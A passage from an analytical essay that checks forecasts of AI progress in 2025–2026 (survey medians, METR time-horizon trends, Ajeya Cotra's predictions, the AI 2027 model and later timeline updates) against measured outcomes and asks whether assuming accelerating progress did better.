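
Forecasters did better on 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of that year, and most of them expected very capable AI by 2030 or soon after. The table below uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Where OpenAI's o3 raised a score during the survey, the first column gives the higher value.

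| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

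Two of the benchmark medians were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. Most of these benchmarks were too new to have a long trend, so there is no good forecast of steady progress to compare the medians with. However, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest, and Epoch AI found that their forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

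Revenue is the clearest case where assuming acceleration would have worked better. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but even threefold growth from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. In the broader figures that Todd compiled, revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, so a forecast that repeated that rate would have been about a third too low.

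### METR's two trends

METR's March 2025 paper on time horizons contained forecasts both with and without acceleration. Its main estimate, that time horizons double every 7 months, used models from 2019 onwards. METR also noted that the pace since 2024 might be faster, with a doubling every 3 to 5 months, but only about six models supported this.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The table extends each trend from there and compares it with METR's estimates for the two models that later set the record.

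| Doubling time | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.0 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 5 months | 2.9 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 4 months | 4.0 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 3 months | 6.7 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Measured | 4.9 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 12.0 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The forecast based on the newer 4-month doubling time was much more accurate than the one based on 7 months. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 4-month forecast and excludes the 7-month one. METR's tentative adjustment for noise in the human task times would lower the estimate to 7.6 hours, still nearly three times the 7-month forecast.

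The first and last measurements in this comparison use different versions of the task set, because METR added longer tasks in January 2026. This is unlikely to change the conclusion. The 7-month trend would have reached even 5.3 hours only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had started with a horizon of about 1.6 hours, twice what METR measured. On the expanded set alone, horizons doubled about every 4 months among models from 2024 and 2025 together, and about every 3 months among those from 2025 alone.

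A forecaster who chose the faster rate in March 2025 relied on a short record, which often misleads, and the same approach had failed with "AI and Compute". One difference is that companies in 2025 had a new and still inexpensive way to improve their models, reinforcement learning, whereas training runs in 2018 were on course to cost more than anyone could pay. A steady doubling time of 3 or 4 months also fits the results well, so they don't show that the doubling time was still shrinking.

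### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra published a forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) on 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on record, at about 5 hours. Cotra wrote that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but forecast 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

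Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. By early March, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. Going from 5 hours to 100 in a year means doubling about every 2.8 months.

The new measurement alone did not justify such a large change. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 with a 7-month doubling time gives about 6.3 hours for early February, which is inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. But Planned Obsolescence also describes agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. These projects had unusually precise specifications, so they may be weak evidence about ordinary software work, but they suggested, independently of METR's tasks, that the old forecast was too low.

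The 24-hour median was very probably too low, but the guess of over 100 hours remains unconfirmed because METR's original tasks give no reliable estimates above 16 hours. Cotra suspected in March that METR would struggle to build tasks that could test that guess.

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 were easier to check. For each of five fields, Cotra had named an easier task that AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in mid-August:

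- Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, and several AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so two of the easier forecasts had come true.
- AI could probably produce a simple visual novel, another of the easier tasks. It had also solved open problems in mathematics that seemed worthy of a top journal, one of the harder tasks, though perhaps it could not yet write the papers well enough.
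- Planning a child's birthday party and making a coherent four-minute film were unclear or close. Organising a wedding was still far off.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast. The evidence for that is fairly weak, since the stated probabilities implied about five successes by December, and by August there had been two clear successes and two likely ones. Cotra had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI. Even so, the forecasts did not prove too bullish, although several people had told Cotra in January that they were.

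### The AI 2027 model

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, relied more heavily on acceleration than any other well-known forecast. Its timelines model extrapolated METR's time horizon until it was long enough for an AI to replace human programmers. In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and AI's contribution to research could shorten the remaining time further.

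One argument for a superexponential curve is that long projects often consist of shorter ones. A team can split a year-long project into pieces that each take a few weeks, so an AI that can handle the planning and every piece might manage a project of any length. Planned Obsolescence takes this argument seriously but doubts that it fully works, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

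The pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. Titotal objected that the date of infinity hardly depended on the starting horizon. The critique also argued that the group had given little evidence for the 10% figure or for the weight on the superexponential version, and that many other curves fitted the same data. Titotal also noticed that a curve the group had put on a public graph did not match the model's output.

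The forecast's score depends on which curve is used. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that time horizons (at 80% success) had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve. The model's curve therefore did well in its first months, but this is weak evidence about acceleration. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve is only about 12% above a steady 4-month trend after nine months, far less than the error in measuring a single model's time horizon.

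Across all their numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, newer data had raised this to about 75%. The individual results varied widely:

| Prediction for 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
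| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June | October |

On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast of no change from the starting score of 72% would have been closer than the scenario's. The scenario also predicted that AI would speed up research sooner than it did. A commentary on the blog Second Thoughts points out that the scenario's authors estimated this effect at only 17% of its predicted size. It adds that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

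Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another member of the team, described the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile fast outcome, which means it was not the team's central forecast. Progress at 65% to 75% of that pace could still be faster than many of the team expected, so the grade does not show that their actual forecasts were too aggressive.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

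Those forecasts have changed several times. The table shows the central dates of Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually expects the fastest progress in the group. The milestones differ between rows, so small differences in dates mean little. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that it would rather keep than its whole human research staff.

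| Date of forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The dates moved later in 2025 because progress was slower than the scenario implied. ryan_greenblatt made a similar change that year after seeing no unusually fast progress, and thought full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably need a large breakthrough. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, partly because the group cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

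In August the group changed its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how superexponential the trend should be, which could lead to "vastly different predictions". The group now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, though its forecast dates hardly changed.

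Three months later, the forecasts changed a great deal, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

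In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. If METR's uncertain estimate is right, a model built to include accelerating progress had underestimated the acceleration. A result this unlikely is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement, and the group had not settled on what was wrong with the model.

The new dates also depend less on further acceleration than the old scenario did. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

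| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Main model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |
| Steady extension of recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's data on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |

Only the first of these methods lets automation speed up progress further. The others extend recent changes without that feedback, although some of the quantities they extend measure how much AI helps. Most of the move to 2027 therefore comes from accepting that progress is already faster, and continued acceleration brings the date forward by several more months. If no company has such an AI by the summer of 2027, the adjusted main model will have failed, but the steady extensions could still be right.

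### Forecasts that the fast pace would fade

Other forecasters expected progress to slow. The early-2026 forecast that reinforcement learning would soon run short of compute also predicted that growth in time horizons would slow during the year, from doubling every 3.5 months back towards doubling every 7 months, and return fully to the slower rate in 2027. Its author expected models to keep the gains from the faster period. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every 7 months.

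Time horizons cannot test this forecast well either, but the ECI allows a rough check. The record was 155.1 in December 2025. Growth at the pre-2024 rate would have raised it to about 163 by 9 November 2026, and growth at the faster rate to about 169. A gradual slowdown should have fallen between the two. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and even if 3 of those points came from recent changes to the index, its score would still be above the faster trend.

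The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 has therefore done badly so far, though it looked plausible in August, when the record had hardly moved for months. It is too early to judge the prediction for 2027. Reinforcement learning may still reach its limits. If it does, and AI's contribution to research keeps up the pace of progress, the forecasters will have predicted the limit correctly but wrongly expected it to cause a slowdown.

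### The scores together

The next table shows which assumption available to forecasters at the time was better. "Steady" includes a steady trend at a recently increased rate.

| Forecast | Assumption | Outcome | Better assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2017–2023 | The new 3.4-month doubling time lasts | About 100-fold growth instead of 570,000-fold | Steady at the old rate, though 15 times too low |
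| MATH, 2021–2022 | Nearly steady in log-odds | 50.3% instead of 12.7% | A jump, which no trend predicted |
| AI company revenue, 2025 | Growth of 2 to 3 times a year | 4.8 times | Acceleration |
| Time horizon, 2025–2026 | 7-month or 4-month doubling time | 12 hours, against 2.7 or 6.7 | Steady at the new rate |
| Cotra's time horizon for the end of 2026 | Slightly faster than the long-run trend | Probably well above 24 hours | Steady at a faster rate, provisionally |
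| *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 | Rate keeps rising | 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace | Slower progress than the scenario, with no steady forecast to compare |
| Slowdown during 2026 | Rate falls back | ECI above its faster trend in November | Steady at the new rate, so far |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Faster rate, with or without further acceleration | Not yet known | – |

The eight rows contain only about three independent cases. The last six concern the same few companies between 2025 and 2027, and most depend on the same models, so a single cause, such as reinforcement learning, could have decided several of them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and Steinhardt's contest also count as one case, because Minerva surprised both sets of forecasters.

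There is even less direct evidence on continuing acceleration. *AI 2027* is the only forecast with a completed period that assumed the rate would rise throughout, and its curve for time horizons was too close to a steady-rate curve to distinguish the two from the results. A better test is under way. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters for the probability that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods, would become three times as fast before 2029. The question has a definition and a deadline, although some participants seem to have understood it differently.
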